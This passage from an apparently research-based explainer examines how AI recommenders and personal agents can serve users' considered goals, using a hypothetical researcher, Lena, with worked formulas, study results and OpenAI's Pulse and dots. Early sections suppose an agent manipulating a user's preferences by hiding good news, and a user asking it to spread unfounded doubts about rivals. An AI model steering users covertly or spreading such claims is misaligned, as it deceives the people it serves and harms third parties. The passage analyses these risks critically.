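All eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare either allow influence that people might reasonably object to or are too cautious to be practical. A cleverer formula may not help, because the scores leave out how the change happened. The agent might have steered Lena by hiding good news about the paper, or by introducing her to an editor who showed her that she had a talent for popular writing. The table could be the same in both cases, but only the first looks like manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise concludes that deciding which of someone's moral preferences an AI should follow requires first understanding why they changed.

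Kanwal and Tran would let the later self judge the outcome, but limit how far and how fast the agent may shift a person's preferences compared with a baseline. Suppose Lena now wants to spend five of her six free hours on the paper. By June she would want to spend four without the agent, but only one with it. The agent is responsible for the three-hour difference, so a limit of two hours would rule out its behaviour. Kanwal and Tran would also forbid the agent from making her factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out hiding the good news. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave open the size of the limits and the choice of baseline. A limit could also block a change for the better, as they acknowledge in the case of addiction.

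The best available answer is probably to let Lena's present self decide what kinds of influence she will accept and her later self judge the results. She might allow the agent to argue openly for the newsletter but forbid it to withhold information about the paper. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for more research on such preferences about how one's preferences change. These preferences don't settle the matter completely, since the agent could influence them too.

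### When the endorsed goal harms others

Suppose Lena thinks calmly about her career and, on reflection, endorses the goal of discrediting the rival research group. She asks the agent to find journalists who will print doubts about the group's data, although she knows the doubts are unfounded. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, points out that people can be fully informed and reason well about means and still aim to harm others. The limit on which goals the agent serves therefore has to come from outside the user's preferences.

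It makes more sense for the agent to rule out wrongs such as deception, threats and invasions of privacy, and to allow fair competition, than to rule out all harm to others. It would then refuse to spread the false story but help Lena publish first. John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else, but harm is a broad notion. If Lena publishes first, the rival group loses credit for a discovery, and if she recruits the only free statistician, another team goes without. An agent that avoided every such loss could hardly recommend a job or a flat.

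Other harms appear only when many people use the agent. If 500 users each have it write to 20 statisticians, and only 100 statisticians work in the field, each statistician receives 100 messages on average. Every user may endorse the search, and no single message does any harm. The developer would have to limit how many requests each statistician receives, even though this makes the agent less useful to some users.

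Someone also has to decide where these limits lie. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes "personalisation within bounds", a proposal to let people adapt a model to their liking as long as they respect certain community values or rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated. Both approaches risk letting a majority restrict unpopular but harmless aims. Forethought accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but still thinks it is generally better for people to decide well by their own standards. That is a reason to keep the list of forbidden aims short and public.

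### Involving users in the design

Developers usually decide for themselves what data a recommender uses, what it optimises and what counts as success. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should share these decisions with users and others whom the system affects. In the usual launch tests, users can influence a design only through measures that someone else chose. Ekstrand and colleagues would even let participants question whether a recommender is needed at all.

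Involvement can range from designers asking people for their opinions to participants having an equal say in a project's goals and outcomes. A single workshop where people comment on the designers' proposal falls well short of an equal say.

Ekstrand and colleagues describe teachers looking for reading material. In interviews, teachers said they often couldn't find what they wanted through Google, or that it was behind a paywall. They wanted free texts that suited their pupils' interests and reading level and fitted the curriculum. A click on a search result shows none of this. If researchers and statisticians helped design Lena's agent, the researchers might ask the developer to count completed papers, and the statisticians might ask for a limit on unsolicited requests.

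Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work of adapting these methods to recommenders has yet to be done, and they expect it to start with small systems. Even specialists can find evaluation measures hard to interpret, participants may want incompatible things, and a company may not accept a measure that reduces its revenue. Participants can help set the default level of pushback and the limits on harm, but they can't speak for every user, and only Lena can say whether she still wants to write the paper.

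## How an agent learns a user's goals

Elicitation means finding out what a user wants by asking, observing or inferring. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts signals by how much effort they take, whether users state their preferences or the platform infers them, and how clearly each signal captures what the platform wants to measure. Pausing over a post takes no effort, but the user may be interested, annoyed or away from the screen. A long interview would show much more clearly what the user wants, but most users wouldn't sit through one every week.

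### Asking the user

An interview lets the agent ask why a user wants something. If Lena says she needs a statistician, the agent might learn by asking that she has already done the analysis and only wants someone to check it, which takes an afternoon rather than three months. It could not learn this from her clicks. Forethought's sketch of an AI coach suggests that the system should let the user do most of the talking and step in only where a question or observation might help. This is sensible because a question can easily shape the answer. An interview also captures only what the user thinks that day, so the agent has to repeat it when circumstances change.

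Typed requests take less effort and can change the recommendations immediately. Forethought's examples include "I'm looking to be challenged today" and "I need something light but not mindless". A conventional ranking formula has no term for such a sentence, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one:

score(user, item, request) = usual score(user, item) + w · v(user, item, request)

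Here v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, and w sets how much that counts. A language model could judge v for each item, but a platform with billions of items can't run it on all of them for every request. The researchers therefore had language models invent requests for simulated film viewers and score how well films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They used these to train a faster system that turns each request and each film into a list of numbers, so that comparing two lists approximates the language model's judgement. The system computes the films' lists in advance and needs only one new list per request. This makes it fast enough to influence both which candidates the recommender gathers and how it orders them.

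Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tested CTRL-Rec. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and another eight using both the filters and typed requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
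| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest are small enough to be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, but the participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' personal connections, and none used the system for more than a few minutes.

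Requests can mislead because people put only a small part of what they want into words. One participant began with a detailed request, realised she didn't want exactly what she had asked for, and saw the value of staying vague. A system may also return loosely related items when it runs out of matches. When the researchers requested "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec's list started with two *Shrek* films and continued with *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. That is harmless for films, but an agent that padded Lena's list of statisticians this way would waste her time and theirs.

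Ratings given days after a recommendation can reflect what happened next. On Friday, Lena knows whether the statistician she wrote to on Tuesday has replied, but she may have forgotten most of what she read that day. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), a study of video recommendations at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each video to capture the reaction while it was fresh. For a funny video, the reaction is most of what there is to judge, but a possible co-author would barely have had time to read Lena's message. The delay should therefore depend on the item, perhaps a day for an article and six weeks for a collaborator.

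Ratings also depend on which users answer. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond. An agent can weight its users' answers in a similar way, but it can't easily tell whether Lena skips the question whenever a recommendation has disappointed her.

### Watching the user

Behavioural data is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user, but engineers can easily misread it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the company's older rules for inferring interests with viewers' own answers. When the rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time.

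Sequences of actions may be more informative than single ones. Forethought proposes that a recommender track which items led people to other things they found worthwhile and which led to things that felt empty. If Lena reads a paper on rare floods and then opens her draft, that sequence is better evidence than how long she spent reading.

A user's documents, email and calendar can reveal facts she might not think to mention. For example, they might show that her draft's section on extreme values is still blank, that nobody has edited the draft for three weeks, and that a conference takes up the last week of May. Forethought imagines a briefing tool that searches the user's email for context, and a "guardian angel" that monitors messages, document changes and busy periods on the calendar to catch mistakes before the user makes them. Forethought expects it will be hard to get all the relevant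 information into such systems, partly because people often struggle to describe their situation.

But an inbox is largely a record of other people's priorities. If Lena's head of department has sent her ten messages about a teaching review and Lena has sent none about the paper, an agent that counts messages will infer that she cares most about teaching. A calendar is similarly biased towards appointments, so a free evening looks like spare time.

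This access also creates privacy risks. Liu and colleagues warn that an assistant which sees several parts of someone's life may infer things the person never disclosed, for example from a weekly hospital appointment and a sudden interest in part-time jobs. Forethought would keep such data on the user's own device where possible. Lena could also share the free slots in her calendar and the folder with her draft, but not her mail, which contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

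### Forethought's aligned recommender

In January 2026, Forethought sketched a recommender that would combine most of these sources. It aims for a feed that people enjoy in the moment and are still glad to have seen weeks later. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. It gathers candidates from several places, including people the user follows, a "maybe read" queue, well-rated items on topics the user has asked about, and whatever is popular. It pays for access where necessary.
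2. It rates each item on several dimensions, using the content itself and other people's reviews.
3. It builds a model of the user's preferences from ratings given a few days later, what the user is drawn to, and where each item led. It also learns when the user would rather have been working, walking or taking a nap. Occasional interviews help to correct the model.
4. It adjusts its suggestions when the user types a request.
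5. If the user wants, it takes account of mood and daily routine, and learns when to ask questions and when to leave the user alone.
6. It can also share its reviews with a central system, so that other people benefit from what this user found worthwhile.

The third step uses several kinds of evidence because each can correct the others, for instance when Lena asks for long articles but never opens them.

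Forethought presents this as a rough research note. It thinks current models could manage each step in a basic form, but perhaps not reliably enough for the whole system to work well. It also worries that people may struggle to know what they want from a feed, or to judge afterwards which items were useful. Another concern is that a good system may need a lot of data about long-term preferences, which might be obtainable only with a good system already in place.

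A developer could struggle to get the ratings needed to improve the system. Lena has little reason to keep rating poor recommendations, and if the system never shows her a statistician, she can't say how useful one would be. Forethought suggests making ratings easier to give and starting with people who want the product enough to put up with a clumsy version. That would bring in ratings, but people who dislike their current feed enough to fill in forms probably differ from those who would join later. The developer would have to check that the early users' ratings still predict what later users endorse.

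### Training a predictor on rare ratings

If Lena rates two items a week, the agent has about a hundred ratings after a year, although it may have considered thousands of items. To estimate ratings for the rest, the developer can ask many users for delayed ratings on a random sample of items, and record signals that are available for almost every item, such as reading time. A statistical model learns how the signals relate to the ratings and can then predict a rating for any other item. Forethought suggests that a few ratings from each user might be enough if occasional interviews keep the predictions grounded in what users say.

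Suppose a developer fits this invented formula to ratings from one to five that users gave a week later:

predicted rating = 3 − 0.05 × minutes + 0.6 if saved + 1.0 if it matches a stated goal

It gives the following results for the two items that competed for the top of Lena's feed:

| | Quarrel | Statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Minutes | 12 × −0.05 = −0.60 | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 |
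| Saved | 0 | +0.60 |
| Matches a stated goal | 0 | +1.00 |
| Predicted rating | 2.40 | 4.45 |

The engagement formula scored the quarrel three times as high as the statistician, while this one scores the statistician well above the quarrel. It still scores some useful items too low. A 40-minute technical article that Lena saves because she needs it for the paper gets 3 − 2 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6, barely more than the quarrel. The developer could correct this by counting minutes differently when an item matches a goal. The agent also has to predict whether Lena will save an item and how long she will spend on it before she has seen it, which adds further errors.

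Meta does something similar on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day it asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from one to five. A small model learns to predict the answers from inputs that include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as predicted likes. The model classified videos correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the older rules. In an A/B test with more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

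These are Meta's own figures, but they suggest that sparse answers can improve a very large recommender. They don't show that the method works for delayed endorsement, because viewers answered immediately and the question was about interests. Lena, for example, could truthfully say the quarrel matches her interests very well.

Bakhshi and colleagues used their predictions more cautiously. Their survey asked how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The system promoted a video only if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted it only if the probability was below 0.38, and did not adjust videos in between. An agent that still has little data could treat its predictions of delayed ratings the same way.

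### How the predictor fails once it chooses

The formula describes items that people rated before the formula was in use. Suppose that at that time people saved things they meant to use, and later used 80% of them. Saved items that people used earned an extra 0.75 points and unused ones earned no extra points, which gives the average bonus of 0.6.

Once the agent recommends whatever scores highest, it starts to find items that people save for other reasons. "Fifty tools every flood researcher should bookmark" takes a minute to skim. If Lena saves it and the agent counts it as a match for her goal, it scores 3 − 0.05 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.55 and ranks above the statistician. But if people use only 20% of such lists, saving one is worth 0.15 points on average, so the prediction is 0.45 too high. If the list also has nothing to do with extreme values, it shouldn't get the point for matching her goal,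 and a fairer prediction would be 3.1.

Writers can make this worse once they notice what the agent rewards. Whoever wrote the quarrel could split it into four three-minute posts, mention flood forecasting in the first line of each, and ask readers at the end to save it for later. Each post would then score 3 − 0.15 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.45, the same as the statistician's score, although the quarrel would be no more useful to Lena than before.

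Even without such tricks, an agent that picks the items with the highest predictions tends to pick ones whose predictions are too high. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its survey predictions and users' real answers. If the relationship is roughly linear, an item whose prediction is two standard deviations above average would be expected to get a real answer only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model can work better for some subjects than for others, such as cats and politics, so a model that predicts well on average may still predict poorly on the topic that matters to a particular user.

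The developer therefore has to keep collecting ratings after launch, including on items that the agent would not have put at the top. Random surveys are valuable because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a small share of users often produces most of the engagement, and people can game both engagement and controls. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random, even on videos that people had skipped. If ratings for saved items start to fall 0.45 points short of the predictions, the developer can cut the bonus from 0.6 to 0.15. Writers may then try to game another signal, so the developer has to keep checking the ratings and adjusting the agent.

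### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to use the timing of people's return visits instead of ratings. System 1 and System 2 correspond to the impulsive and deliberate selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a gripping quarrel might bring Lena back within the hour but have little effect by the next day, whereas a useful article gives her a longer-lasting reason to return.

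They model a user's visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

visit rate at time t = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all past sessions, each at a time t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. A session triggers α₁ extra visits on average through impulse and α₂ through value. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw in the session, so the model can learn which items have lasting effects and rank items by those effects.

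In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Suppose the unit of time is a day and a session triggers 0.25 extra visits through each route. The table shows how much the session adds to the number of visits per day.

| Time since the session | From impulse | From value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 1 day | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 2 days | 0.0003 | 0.034 |

After a day, value accounts for five times as many extra visits as impulse, and after two days for about a hundred times as many. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the two effects. In simulations, ranking by estimated value achieved the highest possible value, while ranking by the mixture of both fell to about half that when the two conflicted even slightly.

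The method depends on impulse fading faster than value. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two fade equally fast, their estimates of what the user valued were badly wrong. Their model also leaves out long-term addiction, a serious omission because the phone experiment showed that habits can last for weeks, and the model could count a habitual visit as a sign of value. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning while their goals go unmet, but they still expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, and cite research linking value to retention.

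Bakhshi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used behaviour and background data to predict whether people would return the next day, then tested whether adding a survey answer improved the predictions. Adding people's stated intention to return raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, but adding their answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%. So a developer can learn little from next-day visits about whether a video was worthwhile, at least beyond what behaviour already shows. This doesn't refute the System-2 model, which uses patterns over longer periods, but a developer can't simply assume that value and return are linked.

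The amount of data needed is another obstacle. One simulation used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help. Their proof also assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which isn't true of a feed that updates after every visit.

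Even with perfect data, the method suits a news service better than Lena's agent, because she may stop using the agent once it has found her a statistician.

### Profiles that users can read and correct

An agent has to store what it learns. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a user profile that starts as a form with empty categories. As the user talks, a language model fills in details such as name, age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone. A separate memory holds short, dated summaries of past exchanges. The system links each new summary to the five most closely related ones and updates them, so that outdated information is less likely to remain.

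This saves Lena from filling out a questionnaire, but she may not know what the agent has concluded. If she jokes that she is hopeless at statistics, the profile might record this as fact, and the agent might then rule out co-authors who expect her to follow the mathematics.

Liu and colleagues argue that users should be able to inspect and correct such profiles. They would also have them cover more than a description of the person, including temporary goals, things to avoid for now, and what the agent may do without asking. No single format suits all of this. Plain language is easy to read but hard for software to apply consistently, lists of numbers work well for searching but users can't edit them, and simple tags leave no room for exceptions. They therefore recommend combining plain language with structured details, and keeping lists of numbers underneath for matching. Part of Lena's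 profile might look like this:

| Entry | Where it came from | Confidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to submit the flood paper by June | Lena said so | High | 30 June |
| No calls before Thursday | Lena said so | High | This Thursday |
| Needs help only with extreme values | Summary of a conversation | Medium | When she finds a co-author |
| Follows the quarrel in her field | Clicks | Low | In 30 days |

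Without the column for expiry dates, "no calls before Thursday" could block her Monday calls indefinitely. Another column shows her that the last entry is only a guess from her clicks, so she can delete it.

However, deleting the entry must change what the agent recommends. If a separate model trained on the user's clicks keeps recommending content about the quarrel, editing her profile gives her no real control over her recommendations. A developer can test for this by editing one entry at a time and comparing the recommendations before and after.

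Users could also take a readable profile with them to another agent. If Lena switched, she wouldn't have to explain the paper and the deadline again. But Liu and colleagues warn that portability achieves little unless users can share only part of a profile, limit what others do with it, check who has used it and withdraw access. Lena might, for instance, let a conference website see her research interests but not her deadline or her worries about the analysis.

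Liu and colleagues make an argument but don't test it. Of these works, the Letterboxd study comes closest to a test, but its participants typed requests for a few minutes rather than maintaining a profile for months. It suggests that people like steering recommendations in their own words, but it can't show whether they would notice a wrong entry in a profile or bother to correct it.

### How often people use controls

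Only a few percent of users on most platforms state their preferences through settings. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users' choices agree well with quality scores and survey answers, so the little data available is good.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 Mozilla study as evidence that controls often have little effect. Lena might stop pressing "not interested" if she has pressed it five times and still sees the quarrel.

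The higher figures from experiments don't show how many people would use such controls unprompted. Participants in the phone study were guided through setting their limits, and those in the Letterboxd study received a $20 gift card and had nothing to do except look for films.

Users can correct an agent mid-conversation, which is an advantage over a settings page. Lena only has to type "nothing more about the feud". But if only 3% of users ever open their profiles, the rest depend on what the agent inferred. The agent should therefore let guesses expire unless the user confirms them, and occasionally ask about an entry that affects many recommendations, such as whether Lena still plans to submit in June.

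## Choosing what to recommend and when to stay silent

At eight on a Tuesday evening, Lena has been working on her draft for half an hour. Her agent has on record that she wants to submit by June and needs help with extreme values, and it has just found a statistician who might suit her. It must now decide whether to tell her. It can't use a feed's ranking formula for this, because that formula always puts something at the top.

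### The value of a suggestion

A developer can score each possible suggestion by what it is likely to do for the goal, minus what it costs the user:

value = expected progress − attention − risk

All the terms need the same unit, and minutes of Lena's time will do. Expected progress is the time a suggestion would save her on average, allowing for the chance that nothing comes of it. Attention is the time she spends reading the suggestion, judging it and finding her place again. Risk is the time she would lose on average to things that could go wrong, such as a co-author dropping out in May.

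The table gives invented values for two moments. If the agent interrupts Lena while she is writing, each suggestion takes another 30 minutes of her attention.

| What the agent does | Progress | Attention | Risk | Value between tasks | Value while she is writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the latest on the quarrel | 0 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −42 |
| Names one statistician and drafts a message | 45 | 10 | 10 | 25 | −5 |
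| Suggests she write down her question for a statistician | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between tasks, the agent should recommend the statistician. While Lena is writing, every suggestion does more harm than good, but a system that had to show something would still pick the statistician, which scores −5. The system can make the right choice only if silence is one of the options it scores.

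Silence has a value of zero here because the other options are measured against it, but it can still harm the user. If conference registration closes at midnight and the agent says nothing, Lena could lose her place. For the statistician, the agent can wait, with almost no loss, until she closes the draft.

### One name at a time

Counting the user's attention also changes how much the agent offers. Suppose each statistician has a 60% chance of suiting Lena, finding a suitable one saves her 60 minutes, and she needs ten minutes to look at each. If the agent sends a list that she reads in full, the best length is two names, which leaves her about 30 minutes better off. A list of ten leaves her 40 minutes worse off, because she spends 100 minutes to be almost certain of saving 60. If the agent offers one name at a time, and another only when she turns the last one down, she gains about 43 minutes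 on average.

This assumes that Lena can recognise a suitable person without comparing several, and that any suitable person will do. Someone choosing a flat to live in for ten years may well want to compare five first.

Often the agent should offer only the next step. If it isn't sure what kind of statistician Lena needs, a full plan for the collaboration would be mostly guesswork, but a one-sentence description of her problem will be useful whoever she asks.

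Sometimes the best suggestion is to close the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed that Lena found harder to stop using kept her going for an average of four items after she had had enough, and her welfare was 6. A stopping point that limited her to at most one extra item would raise her welfare to 9.2. A conventional feed has no natural stopping point because another item is always available, but an agent working towards a goal has one whenever the next suggestion would leave the user worse off.

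OpenAI wrote in a post about what it optimises ChatGPT for that "less time in the product is a sign it worked." The post shows a pop-up telling users they have been chatting a while and asking if it is a good time for a break. A reminder based on chat length is better than nothing, but it would treat an hour on extreme values the same as an hour on the feud. An agent that knew Lena's goal could tell her that she already has the two papers she needs and that the next step is to write.

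### The threshold rule

So far the agent has compared average values, which don't show how unsure it is. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a rule for when software should act without being asked, given that it can only guess what its user wants. He built the rule into LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a classifier first trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

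There are four possible outcomes, because the software either acts or waits and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, *u*, which measures how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, acting is better than waiting when:

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted) > p · u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(wait, unwanted)

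The comparison depends only on two differences. Let G be the gain from acting when the user wants help, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let L be the loss from acting when the user doesn't, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The condition then becomes pG > (1 − p)L, so the software should act when:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a notification about the statistician saves Lena 60 minutes if she wants it and wastes 10 if she doesn't. The threshold is 10/(10 + 60), or 0.14. An email sent in her name also saves her 60 minutes if she wants it, but if she doesn't, she has to apologise to a stranger in a small field, which we can count as a loss of 120 minutes. The threshold is then 120/(120 + 60), or 0.67.

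The threshold for making a recommendation depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

| Action | Gain | Loss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification between tasks | 60 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Notification while she is writing | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
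| Notification the day before a deadline | 240 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Email in her name | 60 | 120 | 0.67 |

The agent can also ask before it sends the email. If answering takes Lena two minutes and she answers truthfully, asking saves her an expected 60p − 2 minutes. Asking is better than staying silent when p is above 2/60, or about 0.03. It is better than sending when p is below about 0.98, because the expected loss from an unwanted email, 120(1 − p), is then more than two minutes. The agent should therefore ask in nearly every case. At a probability of 0.5, asking saves her an expected 28 minutes, while sending loses her 30.

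Two minutes is realistic only if Lena is already talking to the agent. If the question interrupts her and takes 12 minutes in all, asking is the best choice only between 0.2 and 0.9. Her answer may also be unreliable, since people who approve requests all day can start approving them without reading. If she approved one in ten unwanted emails, asking a two-minute question would be better than staying silent only above 0.19.

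Horvitz also studied when to offer help. His team recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. The delay was a matter of seconds and rose with the length of the message, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. If the user didn't respond to an offer, it apologised and disappeared. This is useful evidence about timing, but it came from only "several users", and the paper doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut.

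### What the rule leaves out

Under this rule, the agent judges each interruption separately. At the threshold of 0.14, six out of seven notifications would be unwanted, and the agent would count the seventh as making up for the other six. Suppose each of today's notifications has a 0.2 probability of being wanted, so its expected value is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 4 minutes. By this calculation, the agent could send ten and expect Lena to be 40 minutes better off.

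But the fifth unwanted message of the day is more annoying than the first. If the loss starts at 10 minutes and grows by 5 with each notification, the first is still worth 4 minutes, the second is worth nothing and the third loses her 4 minutes. She may also turn notifications off and then miss the one about the conference deadline. A daily limit is a crude solution, but it forces the agent to compare each day's suggestions with one another.

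When a user ignores a suggestion, repeating it is also a poor response. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an older person who misses a dose of medication. Another reminder helps if the person forgot, but they may be confused, suffering side effects or refusing the drug. If Lena has ignored three messages about the statistician, a fourth is unlikely to reveal why, so the agent should ask her or drop the subject.

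Dependence is harder to weigh. An agent that finds every reference for Lena saves her time on each one, but after a year she may know her own field less well. Ding and colleagues note that AI in general can improve a document while leaving its author with less understanding. They cite studies in which people put in less mental effort and relied too heavily on AI when they couldn't tell which outputs to check. They would let agents take over routine tasks that are low-risk and easy to undo, but have them explain and support more when the user is learning or the stakes are high. Lena might hand over all her scheduling but ask to be taught the statistics of rare floods, even though that is slower. Ding and colleagues propose a framework but don't settle how much a lost skill should count against an hour saved today.

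The rule also depends on the agent's probabilities being right. If the agent puts the chance that Lena wants the email at 0.7, sending it appears to gain her 6 minutes, but if the true chance is 0.5, sending it loses her 30 minutes. Asking would gain her 40 minutes at 0.7 and 28 at 0.5, so the same error does little harm. This is a good reason to ask whenever a mistake would do a lot of harm, even if the agent seems confident.

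Mistaken silence is harder to detect than mistaken speech. LookOut could detect it because a user who wanted the calendar would open it by hand, and the program stored the message they had been reading as an example for its later estimates. Lena's agent can't learn this way, because she can't look up a statistician she has never heard of. Once a month, it could send her a few of the suggestions it held back and ask which ones she would have wanted. Her answers would show whether its threshold for speaking is too high.

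### From Pulse to dots

OpenAI has tried two quite different designs for an assistant that contacts users unprompted. In September 2025 it launched ChatGPT Pulse for Pro subscribers. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) described the aim as helping people make more progress "so you can get back to your life."

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse did research overnight and delivered short visual summaries in the morning. It chose topics from past chats, stored memories, ratings and the news, and from the user's email and calendar if they had connected them. Users could request topics for the next day, and each summary disappeared after a day unless they saved or opened it. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported five to ten summaries a day, each "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation with the chatbot."

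A morning batch interrupts people far less than ten separate messages would. But a system that fills five to ten cards every day has to pad the batch when it has found only one thing worth knowing.

OpenAI began phasing out Pulse in June 2026 and directed users to scheduled tasks, which they set up themselves. Tech Dev Notes' *Scheduled tasks rollout* (2026) reports that these tasks can monitor a website or connected app and notify users only when something meaningful changes, which makes silence the default. OpenAI said proactive help had been most useful when it was personalised, led to action and could be steered by the user. It also cited "strong engagement with tasks" as a sign that people valued having a place for such work, though the phone and Twitter studies cast doubt on inferring value from use.

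OpenAI's current personal agent, called a dot, keeps working between conversations on its own computer in the cloud. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced it on 29 September, and by December *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) described it as available worldwide on the Plus plan and more expensive ones. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

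The dot's permissions fit the threshold rule fairly well, since it has more freedom where a mistake does less harm. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026) quotes a help page on what a dot may do before anyone makes a request. The dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly message other people, change content through connected apps or control a browser. The user has to approve every purchase.

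Since late October, dots have also been able to text some American users unprompted. Users can tell a dot to text only when something needs their attention and to leave routine updates in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *Los dots de ChatGPT ya pueden escribir por iMessage y RCS* (2026). This in effect sets a higher threshold for texts, which are more intrusive than updates in ChatGPT.

OpenAI says that dots have become better at choosing when to check in, and that they ask less often for permission they already have. Its announcement gives no figures for either claim, or for how many unprompted messages people wanted. At launch, users couldn't view or edit the individual memories behind a dot's suggestions, so they had no direct way to find and correct the cause of a strange suggestion.

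### Room for chance

An agent could follow all of this advice and still narrow its user's life. Lena may have become a hydrologist because she wandered into the wrong lecture at nineteen. An agent that scored lectures by progress towards her goals at the time would have sent her to the one she meant to attend. It can only work from the goals she already has, and each suggestion she accepts makes it more likely to offer something similar.

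In principle, the threshold rule can allow for discoveries. If a lecture had a 1% chance of leading to something worth 2,000 minutes to Lena, and would otherwise waste 10 minutes of her time, the threshold would be 0.005 and the agent should mention it. But the agent can't estimate either number well for an interest she doesn't have yet. A developer who wanted people to use the agent more could also justify almost any item this way, including the quarrel.

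A fixed allowance avoids both problems. The agent might include one suggestion a week that is unrelated to her stated goals, and label it as such. At two minutes each, these suggestions would take 104 minutes a year, or about half a percent of her free time.

Moribe and Ushiama (2026) argue in *Beyond Serendipity* that showing people unfamiliar things may not be enough. They built AI agents designed to differ from the user in musical taste. The user and the agent recommended songs to each other, gave their reasons, and added a song to a shared playlist only if both approved. Fourteen people each tried three agents. A "close" peer shared the user's core musical values but had different views on neighbouring kinds of music. A "distant" peer mainly liked another area of music, with a few points in common with the user's taste. The third agent had no taste of its own. The table shows the average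 ratings.

| Measure | Close peer | Distant peer | No taste of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt their interests had expanded | 5.21 | 4.64 | 4.43 |
| Value of the activity | 5.62 | 4.75 | 4.55 |
| Tension or pressure | 2.04 | 2.21 | 2.29 |

The close peer did better than the agent without a profile on the first two measures, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.006. The distant peer showed no significant difference overall, but participants disagreed sharply about it. One gave it 7, the close peer 5 and the agent without a profile 1. Others found the distant peer's suggestions tiring. Several people who liked exploring complained that the agent without a profile accepted whatever they recommended.

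With 14 participants, these results are only suggestive. Moribe and Ushiama tested only for an improvement, and a test that allowed for a change in either direction would roughly double the p-value for expanded interests to 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. Participants rated a session of swapping songs, so their ratings can't show whether they were still listening to the new music a month later.

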